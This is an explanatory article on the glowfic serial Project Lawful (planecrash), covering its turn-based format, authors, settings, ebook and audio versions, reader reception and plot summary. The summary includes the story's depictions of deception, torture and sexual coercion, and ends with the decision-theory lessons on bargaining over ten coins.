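# Project Lawful (planecrash): its format, publication and plot

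## Glowfic, its two authors and their two worlds before 2021

*Project Lawful*, or *planecrash*, is a web fiction of about 1.8 million words that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the pseudonymous writer lintamande posted between 2021 and 2023. It follows Keltham, a young man from a well-run world much like Earth, who dies in a plane crash and wakes on a planet of wizards and gods. There, the servants of Hell try to extract everything he knows while hiding what they are. The story is glowfic, a form in which writers take turns posting as their characters, and each author brought a world from earlier stories.

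### From roleplay to a genre

The Glowfic Wiki's *Real quick glowfic 101* defines glowfic as "a cross between a text roleplay and a coauthored story". In text roleplay, people write to each other in character, mostly for the pleasure of playing. Alicorn and Kappa started glowfic on Dreamwidth, a blogging site with a roleplay tradition. Glowfic has kept some of that tradition, including Milliways, a bar at the end of the universe where characters from unrelated universes meet. They enter through doors in their own worlds that temporarily lead to the bar, and time at home usually stands still while they are there.

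The first thread, "he couldn't have imagined", went up in September 2012, according to the Glowfic Wiki's *Timeline of Notable Community History*. It began Effulgence, a long set of linked stories. Another set, Incandescence, followed in March 2014, and that month Alicorn made a discussion board for the growing group of writers. Most of the titles had to do with light, so people called the stories "glowy RP fiction". In July 2014, while a member called Tulip was making a page for the stories on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, another member, Lambda, shortened the phrase to "glowfic". The stories later got their own website, glowfic.com, which the community calls the Constellation.

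### How a thread works

The basic unit of glowfic is the thread, which is a whole story or a chapter of one. It looks like a discussion on an old internet forum. One author writes the top post, a coauthor replies underneath, and they continue in turn. The set of authors, typically two, is usually fixed from the start, and each author writes the speech and thoughts of their own characters. An author who has finished a turn often tells the other "tag", as in the children's game, so a reply is also called a tag. The site's "Tags Owed" page shows each writer the threads where a coauthor posted last. These terms come from the glossary in the Glowfic Wiki's *General information*.

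Most tags have an icon beside them, a small picture of the character that the author picks to suit the moment. In *What is a Glowfic?*, a short guide for first-time readers, Wes F (2022) explains that the icon can convey the character's expression or dress. Most of the guide is about two buttons on the site that are easy to confuse. "Next" leads to more of the same thread, while "Next Post" jumps to the next chapter, so a newcomer can skip most of a story by accident.

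A tag may have no text at all, so an icon sometimes has to convey a character's reaction by itself. In an invented example, Yudkowsky posts as Keltham, who asks over breakfast which office handles complaints about the government. lintamande replies as Carissa, Keltham's local guide, with an empty tag whose icon shows a fixed, pleasant smile. Yudkowsky has to decide how Keltham interprets the smile, and writes that Keltham takes it for politeness and asks a follow-up question. In the next tag, lintamande describes Carissa's thoughts as she works out who else in the room heard him. The reader now knows what both characters think, though they don't know each other's thoughts.

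Neither author can reshape the opening much once the other has built on it, though small repairs do happen. TV Tropes' *Project Lawful* records that Carissa originally mentioned "a billion dollars" in her first conversation with Keltham, though neither world uses dollars, and that the post now has "a billion gold". But nobody cuts a slow scene from the middle of a thread the way a novelist would in a second draft. Some readers blame the form for the story's slow pace. One, who has spent 16 months podcasting about another novel of over a million words, gave up on *planecrash* after 200,000 words and a single major plot point. Others like the slowness because it lets them stay inside a character's head for so long.

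Glowfic threads can be grouped into continuities or sandboxes. A continuity is a collection of stories by the same coauthors that share a storyline or are meant to meet eventually. A sandbox is smaller and more casual, and usually starts from a question like "what happens if we throw X at Y?" Many sandboxes peter out. *Project Lawful* is a continuity built on a sandbox-style question about what happens if someone from dath ilan is put in the country Hell favours most.

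Writers also reuse characters called templates, who appear in many worlds as recognisably the same person but with a different history in each. The pharaoh in *planecrash*, for instance, is a version of Maitimo, an elf prince from Tolkien's *Silmarillion*, according to the notes on the Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* page. Readers can follow the plot without knowing this.

### Who writes whom

Iarwain is Yudkowsky's pen name on the site. The EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as an American AI researcher and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fiction readers mostly know him for *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long retelling in which Harry thinks like a scientist. lintamande was the more experienced glowfic writer of the two. *in color*, which lintamande wrote with Alicorn, is the wiki's standard recommendation for people new to glowfic.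 lintamande had also already set stories in Golarion, the fantasy world where Keltham lands. The community does not write lintamande's real name.

In *Project Lawful*, Yudkowsky writes Keltham, everything about dath ilan, and a few minor characters, while lintamande writes Carissa and most of Golarion, including most of the people Keltham meets. Alicorn and apprenticebard write smaller parts as guests. Korva is written by apprenticebard, who had helped lintamande develop Golarion. Carissa existed before *Project Lawful*, and the wiki's optional background reading includes *necessities are free*, a short story about her.

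The split suits this plot well because Keltham doesn't know how Golarion works, and Yudkowsky, who writes him, doesn't decide most of what he finds there. But Yudkowsky also added some rules of his own to Golarion, including one that a god may have at most one oracle (a mortal to whom a god grants special powers), and he has joked about the difference between "lintaGolarion" and "ezerGolarion".

### dath ilan

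Yudkowsky invented dath ilan for an April Fool's Day post on Tumblr. He "confessed" to being an ordinary person from a better-organised parallel Earth who had woken up in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body, so none of his famous ideas were his own. *how dath ilan coordinates around solving ai alignment* reproduces passages that joke about his work on AI. In them, the narrator recalls that nobody in dath ilan ever discussed advanced machine intelligence, and concludes that the serious people must have decided public talk would make things worse.

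Yudkowsky later rebuilt dath ilan on a stranger premise, that "the median person is Eliezer Yudkowsky". The Alignment Forum's *dath ilan* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an average dath ilani is raised on Earth. They would read about causal decision theory, the standard view that you should choose whatever act causes the best results, and invent timeless decision theory instead. Under this theory, which is Yudkowsky's own, you choose as if you were deciding the output of a calculation that other people may also be running or predicting.

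A billion people live in dath ilan under one world government, Governance, in a society that calls itself Civilization. The average person would have an IQ of 143 on Earth, after generations of subsidies for parents with traits Civilization wants more of. Children learn economics and decision theory at school, and prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, inform many public decisions. Civilization holds an annual Oops It's Time To Overthrow the Government Festival. It freezes nearly everyone at death in the hope of reviving them, and even a murderer can call the Surreptitious Head Removers, who will preserve the victim's head and are sworn to secrecy. In one passage, a character says that about a hundred people a year die permanently. The lower-case name also has an in-world reason: in the dath ilani language, Civilization's name lacks the marker that goes on a person's name.

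A smaller group, the Keepers, train much harder in reasoning and look after ideas too dangerous to spread. At some point dath ilan hid its entire past from its citizens, putting away the old books and mothballing the old cities. In an earlier scene that hints at why, the highest Keeper secretly warns the legislators that the universe has turned out more dangerous than anyone had hoped. The Keeper asks them to halt several technologies and to set up a hidden project that would absorb about a fifth of the world's smart people.

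The missing history is convenient for a storyteller because a dath ilani who lands somewhere badly run has almost no idea what a badly run society looks like. Yudkowsky and Alicorn had already tried this with Thellim, a dath ilani matchmaker. She lands in Velgarth, the world of Mercedes Lackey's Valdemar novels, in *a dath ilani matchmaker in King Randale's court*, and in another glowfic world in *but hurting people is wrong*. The second is the only thread set partly in dath ilan itself, according to the Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan*. Project Lawful drops Keltham into a much worse place.

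### Golarion

Golarion belongs to Paizo, which publishes the tabletop roleplaying game Pathfinder, an offshoot of Dungeons & Dragons. The game gives people and gods an alignment, which is their position on two scales, from Lawful to Chaotic and from Good to Evil. In the story, alignment is a fact of nature and decides where people go when they die.

There are nine afterlives, one for each combination. Good people go to Heaven if they were Lawful, Elysium if Chaotic, and Nirvana if neither. Evil people go to Hell if they were Lawful, the Abyss if Chaotic, and Abaddon if neither. People who were neither Good nor Evil go to Axis if they were Lawful, the Maelstrom if Chaotic, and the Boneyard if neither.

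The Glowfic Wiki's *Dungeons and Dragons* describes the sorting in lintamande and apprenticebard's version as working like a court. Someone who dies with no resurrection arranged goes to trial almost at once before a psychopomp, a spirit that deals with the dead. Nirvana sends an advocate to every trial to argue that even very evil people deserve paradise. The other afterlives send an advocate if they think they can win or, in the Chaotic ones, if someone there wants to go. People who have sold their souls get no trial.

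Hell belongs to Asmodeus, the Lawful Evil god of contracts, tyranny and slavery. Some of the damned become devils after centuries of torture. Carissa considers Abaddon worse, since souls there get eaten and stop existing. Because the verdict depends on what people did in life, a government can influence how many of them go to each afterlife. In Cheliax, the country that serves Asmodeus, Hell encourages casual sex because it leads to abortions and infanticides, which count as Evil.

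lintamande and apprenticebard changed a lot of Paizo's world. They made the Good afterlives good, where any change to a person's character is generally voluntary, because otherwise, lintamande explains, all of the afterlives looked like "an ongoing atrocity". They made countries react to one another's wars and revolutions. They also made most of Golarion more sexist than Paizo has it, out of interest in how magic and poverty would shape the lives of women. And they rewrote Iomedae, the Lawful Good goddess, from someone who became a god at 30 into a politician and general who did it at 60, and whose priests now hold a review after each of her visions to see whether they could have managed without it.

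The priests worry because gods give something up to perform miracles. A god who saves a hundred thousand people has probably given up something almost as valuable elsewhere, and treaties limit what any god may do in the mortal world. A Lawful god can also prove to another god that it never lies, by showing its workings, which the notes compare to source code. A Chaotic god may be just as honest but can't prove it. Mortals can't either, and mostly misunderstand what Law is. The two worlds are connected here, since Keltham's school taught the mathematics of when agents can trust each other. The wiki's notes already list *planecrash* among the Golarion threads, though, so some of this may have come out of the collaboration itself.

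The people in this world can see some of the game's rules at work. All educated people know that spells come in ranks, called circles, and that a wizard can cast only so many of each per day, but nobody has heard of character levels or experience points. The rules also appear in the prose. In *the meeting of their minds*, one of the *Project Lawful* threads, a man preparing to read Carissa's mind picks a "Heightened Extended" scroll because the ordinary second-level spell is too weak to get enough out of her.

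### The quarrel over the rules

This lets readers check the story against the game's rules. One commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement of the story on LessWrong, the forum he founded, was mostly enjoying it but objected that the authors were breaking the rules. The commenter had 22 years of experience with Dungeons & Dragons and Pathfinder, 19 of them running games, and argued that the point of putting a character in a world that runs on a game is that readers can look up the rules and try to solve his problems before he does. That only works if the author can't change the rules along the way.

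Yudkowsky answered that the published rules don't describe a stable world. Any wizard who can make magic items can turn 500 gold pieces of materials into a 1,000-gold item every eight hours, so clever people would have upended the economy long ago. He wrote that he and lintamande had mostly been weakening magic, because otherwise Golarion couldn't look the way it does. The commenter didn't object to that sort of change, and praised the story's invention of spellsilver, a scarce metal that item-makers use up.

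The harder case was a minor spell called Message. In the rulebook, the caster speaks an incantation in a strong voice, gestures with a piece of copper wire and points at each recipient. The caster can then whisper to them from a distance, and a bystander has about the same small chance of overhearing as of hearing someone draw a bow. In the story, the Chelish officials who are deceiving Keltham seem to use the spell as silent telepathy while he sits next to them. The commenter argued that without silent telepathy, large parts of the deception would fail or need rewriting.

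Yudkowsky conceded that he had overlooked the possibility of being overheard. He said that most of the apparent telepathy was security wizards reading a character's thoughts with another spell and passing them on by Message. He was aiming for "reasonably hard fantasy" without strict loyalty to Pathfinder, where "once the characters see something it ought to go on being true". "Above all," he added, "it's hard decision theory."

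That seems a fair answer to the complaint that the story departs from Pathfinder, which the authors had never promised to follow. It is a weaker answer to the commenter's follow-up, that relaying thoughts through a third person should cause a noticeable delay and can't account for every scene. More awkwardly, the Message spell follows the rulebook when Keltham first learns it but not later, which is a problem by Yudkowsky's own standard. Another commenter, who didn't know the Pathfinder rules and defended the authors' right to change them, had also found it hard to believe that so many people could hold silent conversations around Keltham without giving themselves away.

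## Posting, length, hosting and ebooks, 2021 to 2026

That argument took place under Yudkowsky's announcement of the story on LessWrong in 2022. He and lintamande had posted the first thread in 2021, and the text had already passed 1,000,000 words. Yudkowsky recommended it to people who had read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and found Harry too cautious, the lectures too short and the relationships "way way way too healthy". He also warned that the story was even less suitable for children and contained sex, math, and kink practices meant to get people damned.

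### Three names and many threads

Yudkowsky used three names for the story in the announcement, with slightly different meanings. *planecrash* is the name of the continuity on glowfic.com, so it covers all the main threads. *Mad Investor Chaos and the Woman of Asmodeus* is the first thread, which Yudkowsky calls Book 1, though people also use the title for everything that follows. Project Lawful is the research group in the story, and Yudkowsky uses its name for the whole work and for a website. One reader who loved the story wasn't sure which title was the real one.

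On the Glowfic Wiki, the first three threads run in this order:

1. *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*
2. *project lawful and their oblivious boyfriend*
3. *my fun research project has more existential risk than I anticipated*

*the meeting of their minds* comes much later. Yudkowsky and lintamande wrote most of the story together, but other writers joined as the research group grew. At one point the newest thread had five authors, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Rational actors don’t respond to threats*. Yudkowsky and lintamande finished the story in 2023.

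The Glowfic Wiki's page for Project Lawful lists a side thread, *a dath ilani EMT in queen abrogail's court*, in which Yudkowsky and Swimmer963 send a dath ilani ambulance medic to Cheliax. Yudkowsky set another side thread in Cheliax as part of a fashion, from around May 2022, for threads in which characters from one author's world review fiction that other authors send in from theirs.

Worlds imagined as if their author were the average person, like dath ilan, became popular in 2021, starting with Yudkowsky's threads, according to Glowfic Wiki's *Glowfic Events and Trends*. Two other writers had tried something similar the year before. Glowfic writers have also kept using Cheliax as a setting, including in a large shared roleplay in 2024 and 2025 about a Chelish Constitutional Convention.

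### ProjectLawful.com

ProjectLawful.com is a second address for the threads on glowfic.com, with the same forum layout. Readers can log in there with a Google account or an email address to keep track of how far they have read. Yudkowsky recommended logging in, which makes sense because few people will finish the story in a month.

The start of the first thread put some people off. It has content warnings, including one that the country Keltham lands in is a dictatorship run by "the literal forces of literal Hell". Keltham takes a long time to learn this, and one reader complained that even a glance at the warnings had revealed enormous spoilers. That reader wanted the warnings hidden behind a button, not removed.

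Another commenter objected to giving newcomers a guide to the format, arguing that people leave because the page looks unfamiliar and that a guide makes it look even more so. The commenter thought one line telling them to read downward would be enough.

The lack of chapters is a more practical problem. One reader, used to books that provide stopping points, gave up about four times before learning to decide when they had read enough for one day. Another said that good places to stop for the night were sometimes very far apart.

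### How long it is

The whole work is 1.8 million words long, nearly three times the length of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. One reader finished it in about six weeks at three hours a day, or roughly 126 hours at 240 words a minute.

A fan called Cakoluchiam has made a table of contents that gives a better sense of the pace. It divides the opening into chapters, with a word count for each and usually a quotation to show where to stop reading. Cakoluchiam calls the first thread Volume I and splits it into several "books", so Book One in the table is only a small part of what Yudkowsky calls Book 1.

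The prologue and the first three of these smaller books come to 91,133 words, about 5% of the story, and cover roughly one day. Keltham arrives in Golarion and goes to bed about 37,600 words in, at the end of Chapter 12. Breakfast starts after Chapter 16, and lunch doesn't start until Chapter 28. The morning takes about 50,000 words, the length of a short novel, and the afternoon takes another 33,000. At the end of Chapter 38, Keltham is still deciding what to do "with the last of his day". (The chapters of Book Three add up to about 1,600 words less than the total printed above them, but this hardly affects the comparison.)

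At that rate, four months would have taken more than seven million words. Yudkowsky and lintamande must have sped up the story's pace a great deal, because *the meeting of their minds* takes place about four months after Keltham arrives.

### Ebooks and web readers

Readers who disliked the website began making their own versions while the authors were still posting. Several asked for plain text without usernames or forum formatting, and one called the story "borderline unreadable" in its original layout. Others pointed out that plain text would lose the wordless tags and that many scenes are hard to follow without the names showing who is speaking. One commenter thought the icons were a minor loss but the names were essential.

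One early script, glowfic-dl, downloads a thread and turns it into an epub, a common ebook format. A reader posted an epub of the story so far and hoped, but didn't promise, to update it every day. Someone else wrote a script that put the pictures and names on the right of the text, so that readers would notice the face out of the corner of their eye and know who was speaking without stopping to read the name.

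Glowflow, a web reader built on glowfic-dl, could open any glowfic thread in a browser without most of the clutter, so people didn't have to move files between devices. Its maker had given up on *Mad Investor Chaos* twice because of the formatting, then read for two hours in one night after building the tool. When readers asked for changes, the maker added a dark mode, adjustable text boxes and shorter sections. Glowflow worked less well for people who wanted the newest posts. One of them found it still showing an old copy days after the authors had added more, and the maker admitted not having expected anyone to use it for an unfinished story.

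QuartzLibrary's glowpub is a more thorough tool. According to *glowpub 0.5.0* on Docs.rs, a single command downloads all of *planecrash*, including images, and produces epubs and web pages that work offline. Readers can shrink the icons, put the whole story in one epub, or adapt the text for text-to-speech software.

Writers on the site can fold a passage away under a short summary, so that readers see it only if they click. Some e-readers can't handle this, so glowpub can print the passage unfolded, but this reveals anything the writer had hidden as a spoiler. Lib.rs (2025), a catalogue of software written in the Rust programming language, dates glowpub's first three packaged releases to between 30 January and 1 March 2025, so work on it continued well after the story ended. Its audience was small, at about 165 downloads a month.

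Mike Scher started reading the story on holiday and found a phone annoying to read on, especially in the sun. The existing glowpub ebook didn't work on Scher's e-reader, so Scher wrote a new converter, reusing files that glowpub had already downloaded. It produces three versions of the content, each in five layouts:

- The default version has the standard text.
- A second version has the safe-for-work chapters.
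- A third has only the main story, without the sandboxes or lectures.

Scher recommended the "inline" layout for small or basic devices and the "avatars" layout, which has the icons, for everything else. A commenter preferred a third layout, "avatars-moreinfo", as the closest to the original because it also keeps the characters' short taglines.

None of the layouts named the author of each tag when Scher released them, though Scher said "avatars-moreinfo" had room for the names and planned to look into it. The omission matters less where Yudkowsky and lintamande are the only authors than in a thread with five. The same commenter reported a formatting bug on page 11,657.

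### Audio and the read-along

In *Project Lawful Audiobook*, a fan announced an unofficial recording with a full cast of AI voices from ElevenLabs. Eight episodes were out by then, and the written story was complete except for its epilogue. One listener had been unable to read the text because the changing icons for the same character were so confusing, though other readers didn't want to lose them. This listener found the story easy to follow once each character had one voice. Audio has its own weakness, since an empty tag gives a narrator nothing to read.

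Someone who later asked for a single downloadable file put the audio at 195 episodes, or about 150 hours, which is roughly 24 hours more than the reader who took six weeks needed.

The table of contents was made for a podcast, It Makes Sense If You Understand Decision Theory (IMSIYUDT), whose hosts read the story along with their listeners. The podcast began on 10 April 2023 with *IMSIYUDT 01*, subtitled "A Whole Heckin' Heap of Exposition". In *IMSIYUDT 04* (2023), on 1 May, the hosts set the following week's reading, which ended just before Keltham's first lunch. This brought the total to about 91,000 words in five weeks, a pace at which the whole story would have taken nearly two years. The show ran on the feed of The Methods of Rationality Podcast, which by episode 10 was asking listeners to help fund a *Project Lawful* audiobook.

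A listener defended the opening in a comment on the first episode. Much of the exposition describes Pathfinder's existing world, and the listener was glad the authors hadn't assumed everyone knew it. The listener had read more than 200,000 words before finding out that the setting came from a game.

### Whether it is too long

The podcaster who gave up at 200,000 words blamed the way people write glowfic. Taking turns is so enjoyable that authors can produce hundreds of thousands of words almost without effort, mostly for themselves and perhaps a few friends who are watching. Other readers don't share that fun, so they need plot, character or ideas to hold their interest. In 200,000 words, a novelist could build a world, take characters through a conflict that changes them, and then do most of it again in a second book. The podcaster felt that *planecrash* had used that many words to cover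 what would normally take about 25,000.

The podcaster didn't dislike long books in general. Their two favourites were *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and *Worth the Candle*, which is 1.6 million words long.

The table of contents supports the complaint as it applies to the opening. The complaint is weaker as a judgement on the whole story, because the podcaster stopped after about 11% of it, before the story begins to cover time much faster, though more days don't always mean more plot.

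It's also unclear how much of this is due to the glowfic format. Another reader who abandoned *planecrash* went on to read a lot of other glowfic and came to enjoy it more than regular books. They suspected that *planecrash* itself wasn't dense enough, or that they didn't like its characters enough to spend so long with them. They would gladly have read something just as long about other characters.

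Even some readers who liked the story thought it could be shorter. One could imagine liking a version half or a third as long even more, but wondered whether fans would agree on what to cut. Another, who counted the characters' thought processes among the story's strengths, would have trimmed only some places, but said that anyone who didn't enjoy those thoughts could cut most of the text without losing anything. Another reader thought some of the lectures were too long but "didn't mind much", and was obsessed with the story for months.

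The best argument for keeping the length is that the story teaches much of its material through events. One reader called it among the most comprehensive ways to learn decision theory, and said that many of the lessons come from what happens to the characters rather than from the lectures. If so, a collection of the best explanations would leave out a lot of what people learn from the book. Plenty of people want such a collection anyway. *How can I efficiently read all the Dath Ilan worldbuilding* asks whether anyone has gathered the relevant excerpts. Its poster had enjoyed a long passage about dath ilan but got only 30 pages into the glowfic.

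The same difficulty came up when LessWrong users considered the announcement for their review of the best posts of 2022. One user voted against it, even though the story had been influential, because the announcement contained none of the story's ideas and good passages would be hard to choose. The voter compared this to a $10,000 reward for compiling Robin Hanson's writing, which nobody had earned in more than two years. Another user gave the post a high score and suggested printing a few pages of the story for flavour, with a link to the rest.

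Scher's main-story edition is shorter because it leaves out the sandboxes and lectures. It wouldn't much help the podcaster, who found the maths and decision theory interesting and wanted the story around them to move faster.

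## The plot from the plane crash to Keltham's discovery

Keltham dies in a plane crash in the prologue, which is 365 words long according to the fan-made table of contents on the Glowfic Wiki. Flying is about the most dangerous thing ordinary people in dath ilan do, because a bad crash can destroy a brain before anyone can freeze it. Keltham's crash is that bad, so by his world's standards he is permanently dead. Instead he wakes on Golarion near the Worldwound, a cold and dangerous place where demons keep pouring into the world. There he meets Carissa Sevar, a wizard with the Chelish army that helps hold the demons back.

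### What Keltham and Carissa want

Keltham wants to get rich, marry about two dozen women and have 144 children. He is more selfish than most dath ilani and doesn't expect to qualify for Civilization's subsidies for parents. He wants to raise the children with his own money to make Civilization admit that it badly misjudged the value of selfishness.

When Keltham first comes under Owl's Wisdom, a spell that sharpens judgement, he realises that he would have failed in dath ilan, ending up with an ordinary job and at most one child. Much later, the narration reveals that Civilization did want more of him, though he will probably never learn this. He feels things strongly and is easily made happy, which would have outweighed his selfishness. Civilization would have liked him to have four children, if only out of curiosity.

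Carissa wants a quiet life in which nobody important notices her. After that she wants to die, go to Hell and be remade as a devil, whatever torture that takes. She is selfish about most things, but she can't stand the thought of even a stranger's soul being destroyed. According to TV Tropes, Keltham makes her more impatient for Hell. Becoming a devil means losing free will, and when Carissa first reads Keltham's mind, his thoughts are so orderly that she thinks they show what that might be like.

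Their first conversation is a cheerful misunderstanding. Keltham reasons that if nobody like him has ever turned up before, there must be enormous profits that nobody has been able to take. Carissa, who has just heard that his people stop existing when they die, suggests putting Asmodeus in touch with dath ilan so that Hell can collect their souls. Keltham is delighted and says this is exactly what he means. At this point Carissa is being honest with him and thinks her proposal would rescue his people.

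### Founding the Project

Carissa alerts the government, and by the end of the day she and Keltham have teleported to a building with plumbing. The quotations in the table of contents convey some of the panic that follows. One evening chapter ends with a demand for an emergency meeting "RIGHT NOW", and one from the next morning ends with "STOP IGNORING URGENT REPORTS".

Cheliax surrounds Keltham with selected students of magic, and together they become Project Lawful. He believes he has joined a business venture that will make everyone involved rich. Besides the usual dath ilani education, he has read a lot of fiction about people who bring industry to backward worlds, which included technical details such as how to mass-produce sulphuric acid. He discovers that Prestidigitation, a minor spell, can replace chemical equipment that nobody on Golarion has. He spends much of his effort trying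 to produce spellsilver, a scarce metal needed to make magic items.

Cheliax wants to use all this to conquer the world. It also knows that Keltham will probably find out the truth one day, and hopes that by then he will be Evil enough to stay.

Carissa does not go unnoticed and ends up giving orders on the Project. The two most powerful people in the country spend a disproportionate amount of time on it. Queen Abrogail Thrune II is a tyrant who enjoys torture and can't bear how badly everyone else does it. In a side thread, she explains that pain only improves people's work if they know what to do differently. She once threatened wizards with a spectacular death unless they closed the Worldwound within a year, to check that they weren't being lazy, and found that they didn't know how. The high priestess, Aspexia Rugatonn, comes across as a kindly grandmother and wants to serve Asmodeus exactly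 as he would wish. People who can't work out how to be useful within his instructions constantly annoy her.

The researchers want very different things:

- Pilar Pineda is sincerely devoted to Asmodeus. She has the chance to stay in Elysium, one of the pleasant afterlives, and turns it down so that she can eventually go to Hell. She is bad at being selfish, though. When she says she might give her share of the Project's income to the church, a colleague compares her to a paladin, a holy warrior who serves a Good god.
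- Asmodia would rather stop existing than go to Hell, which Carissa finds almost incomprehensible. She works on keeping the deception consistent.
- Ione Sala serves Nethys, the god of magic and knowledge, as his oracle. This makes her useful to Cheliax but hard to trust.
- Meritxell has a talent for disguise, and much of her work involves Keltham's sex life.
- Korva's company makes Asmodia happy, and Asmodia can't figure out why. Their dialect has a word for "friend" but doesn't use it for anything.

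Most of the researchers also sell their souls under pressure, in return for a permanent ability to see magic. These sales leak information because Hell has a market in souls. According to the notes on the Glowfic Wiki, Merenre, a character from the rival country of Osirion, knows about nine young women whose souls are fetching high prices in that market, but he doesn't know about Pilar or Ione. At another point Carissa wears Keltham's shirt, which is terrible for secrecy, according to the notes.

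### How the deception works

The staff pretend to live in an invented version of Cheliax that has the same name and geography as the real one but doesn't torture people. They call it alterCheliax among themselves. Each of them plays someone who might have grown up there, so Ione has to work out what "alterIone" would say. They coordinate through the security wizards' silent messages while Keltham is in the room. Readers follow both sides, so they usually know how he is being fooled.

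Keltham wonders about a conspiracy. In one scene he asks the class what share of birds are spies or wizards' familiars, and they settle on about one in a thousand. He estimates that dath ilan has 100 billion birds. If Golarion has as many, 100 million of them would be spies or familiars in a world of a billion people, or one for every ten inhabitants. Either the class's answer is wrong or somebody has lied to him about the population, and a larger population would mean a conspiracy with more resources.

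In fact, the students had no idea how many birds there are. One explains that they were thinking of birds that land on an academy windowsill and watch you. Ione then directly asks Keltham what their answer would have revealed if they were all deceiving him, and he tells her.

Keltham tests his suspicions poorly. He asks the people he suspects, accepts their explanation and then tells them which inference he was drawing, so they know what to be careful about next time. TV Tropes calls his attempts to uncover the conspiracy "half-hearted or half-baked". This is partly excusable, since the narration describes him as noticeably less reflective than the average dath ilani. He is also wary of reading too much into small clues. A chapter from his first morning ends with the thought that anyone who looks for enough tiny signs "will eventually find some".

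Ione's question alarms Asmodia. She warns that Keltham might think people are twice as likely to ask such things if there is a conspiracy, and that ten doublings would take his suspicion from 0.1% to over 100%. She notices that this can't be right. She has doubled the probability, but evidence of this kind doubles the odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. Ten doublings turn that into 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even, so she still has good reason to worry.

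Ione answers that silence would have been worse. People who don't risk torture for asking the wrong question ask such questions all the time, and Keltham would notice if nobody around him dared to be clever. "You don't understand the world you're trying to fake," she tells them. Carissa replies that she had already refused permission for a similar conversation. If Ione keeps ignoring orders, Carissa will have her turned into a statue when the scheme collapses. Abrogail uses this punishment on people who want to go to Hell, since they don't much fear death.

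Ione seems to have the better argument, but Carissa wins by threatening her, a habit that makes alterCheliax so hard to imitate.

Readers disagree about how competent this makes Cheliax. One reviewer on LessWrong admired how sane its institutions are, with capable people in nearly all the important jobs. A commenter replied that the story mostly shows Cheliax on its best behaviour. Keltham can't be forced to help and expects the people around him to think, so the Project has to tolerate thinking, which Cheliax punishes elsewhere. The bird scene supports the commenter, because even on the Project someone is nearly turned to stone for raising the cleverest objection in the room.

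### Sexual coercion

This part of the story contains rape and other sexual abuse. The women on the Project are expected to have sex with Keltham whether or not they want to, and their superiors ask only whether they can act well enough to hide any unwillingness. Keltham is a sadist who wants willing partners. Cheliax hopes to get him used to women who pretend to be reluctant, and then trick him into committing an actual rape.

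Keltham is also a victim of the scheme. Meritxell sometimes uses magic to look like someone else, including the queen, before having sex with him. At other times, the woman he thinks is Meritxell is someone else. Abrogail uses such deceptions to have him unknowingly father children with several women, including herself.

An official called Subirachs also punishes Carissa by having Elias Abarco, another member of the Project's staff, rape her. Abrogail is furious, but only because the punishment could have exposed the deception. She wants the same done to Subirachs and Abarco, and asks why nobody tried a pit of venomous spiders as the punishment instead.

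### The lectures

Keltham teaches because his technology depends on habits of thought that nobody on Golarion has. He starts with formal logic on his first full day, and treats the class rather like bright children. One chapter ends with an instruction to say "any really bad wrong answers" aloud, which is unusual in a country where wrong answers can be dangerous.

In the probability lessons he uses examples from magic. In one, 40% of fifth-circle wizards know the spell Dimension Door, 80% know at least one of Dimension Door and Teleport, and 30% know both, and the question is how many know Teleport. A student called Gregoria imagines a hundred wizards. Eighty know at least one of the spells and forty of those know Dimension Door, so the other forty know only Teleport. Adding the thirty who know both gives seventy. She gets it right, but worries that she hasn't used the rule he taught them.

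A later lecture is about wanting things consistently. Suppose someone will give two apples for a banana, two bananas for a cherry and two cherries for an apple. If they start with eight apples, they can end up with four bananas, then two cherries, then one apple. Having a fixed price in cherries for each good would prevent this. Keltham asks whether avoiding such losses guarantees fixed prices. It doesn't, because someone who buys bananas for 11 cherries, sells them for 14 and refuses everything in between can't be made to lose goods this way, yet has no single price for bananas. But if one stranger offers 13 cherries for a banana and another sells bananas for 12, that person misses a profit of one cherry. Only someone who avoids both mistakes behaves as if each good had a single price.

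The students have to follow this while acting. Peranza, who answers many of the questions, plays a flirtatious alterPeranza who thinks Keltham is nice and trusts him. When he tells her to stop guessing his tricks and look at the mathematics, it sounds enough like a rebuke that she falters in the role. She has practised doing hard mathematics under pressure, but not while playing someone else. The subject is also uncomfortable for people who have a price in Hell, and one listener's reaction is that Dis, a part of Hell, "has priced us all correctly".

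### Dividing ten coins

The best-known lesson is about bargaining in what economists call the ultimatum game. Two people have ten coins to divide. One proposes a split, and if the other refuses it, neither gets anything. If the second person accepts anything better than nothing, the first can offer a single coin. But if the second refuses everything below five, two honest people who disagree slightly about what is fair will both get nothing.

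In dath ilan, children learn to refuse unfair offers some of the time. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes the passage with the total changed to ten coins. If the fair split is 5 and 5 and the proposer wants to keep 6, the other person should accept with a probability just under 5/6. On average, the proposer then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 coins, the amount a fair offer would have brought. If the proposer wants to keep 7, the probability should be a bit further below 5/7, so that asking for more gets the proposer less on average.

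A comment on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* shows that the story itself uses 12. The fair split there is 6 and 6, and a child offered 5 accepts with a probability just under 6/7. An adult called a Watcher interrupts to stress that this isn't about hitting back harder. The other child may have made an honest mistake, so the refusals should be just frequent enough to remove the profit from an unfair offer.

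The rule wastes some of the coins. *ultimatum game* works through the case where the responder accepts four coins out of ten 83% of the time. The proposer expects 4.98 coins and the responder 3.32, so on average 1.7 coins go to waste. Harsher rules waste more. A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* had considered accepting four coins out of ten 40% of the time and one coin 10% of the time, which also makes the fair split the proposer's best offer but ruins far more deals. In one set of experiments, people accepted four dollars out of ten 79% of the time, close to Yudkowsky's rule, but accepted one dollar only 20% of the time, compared with about 55% under his rule.

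Repeated offers are harder to deal with. A proposer could ask for nine coins, get them about half the time, and offer an even split after a refusal, averaging about seven coins. The responder can prevent this by ruling out any further offers after a refusal, but would then also miss a better offer made for honest reasons. The rule also works best if the proposer knows about it in advance, as everyone in dath ilan does because they learned it as children.

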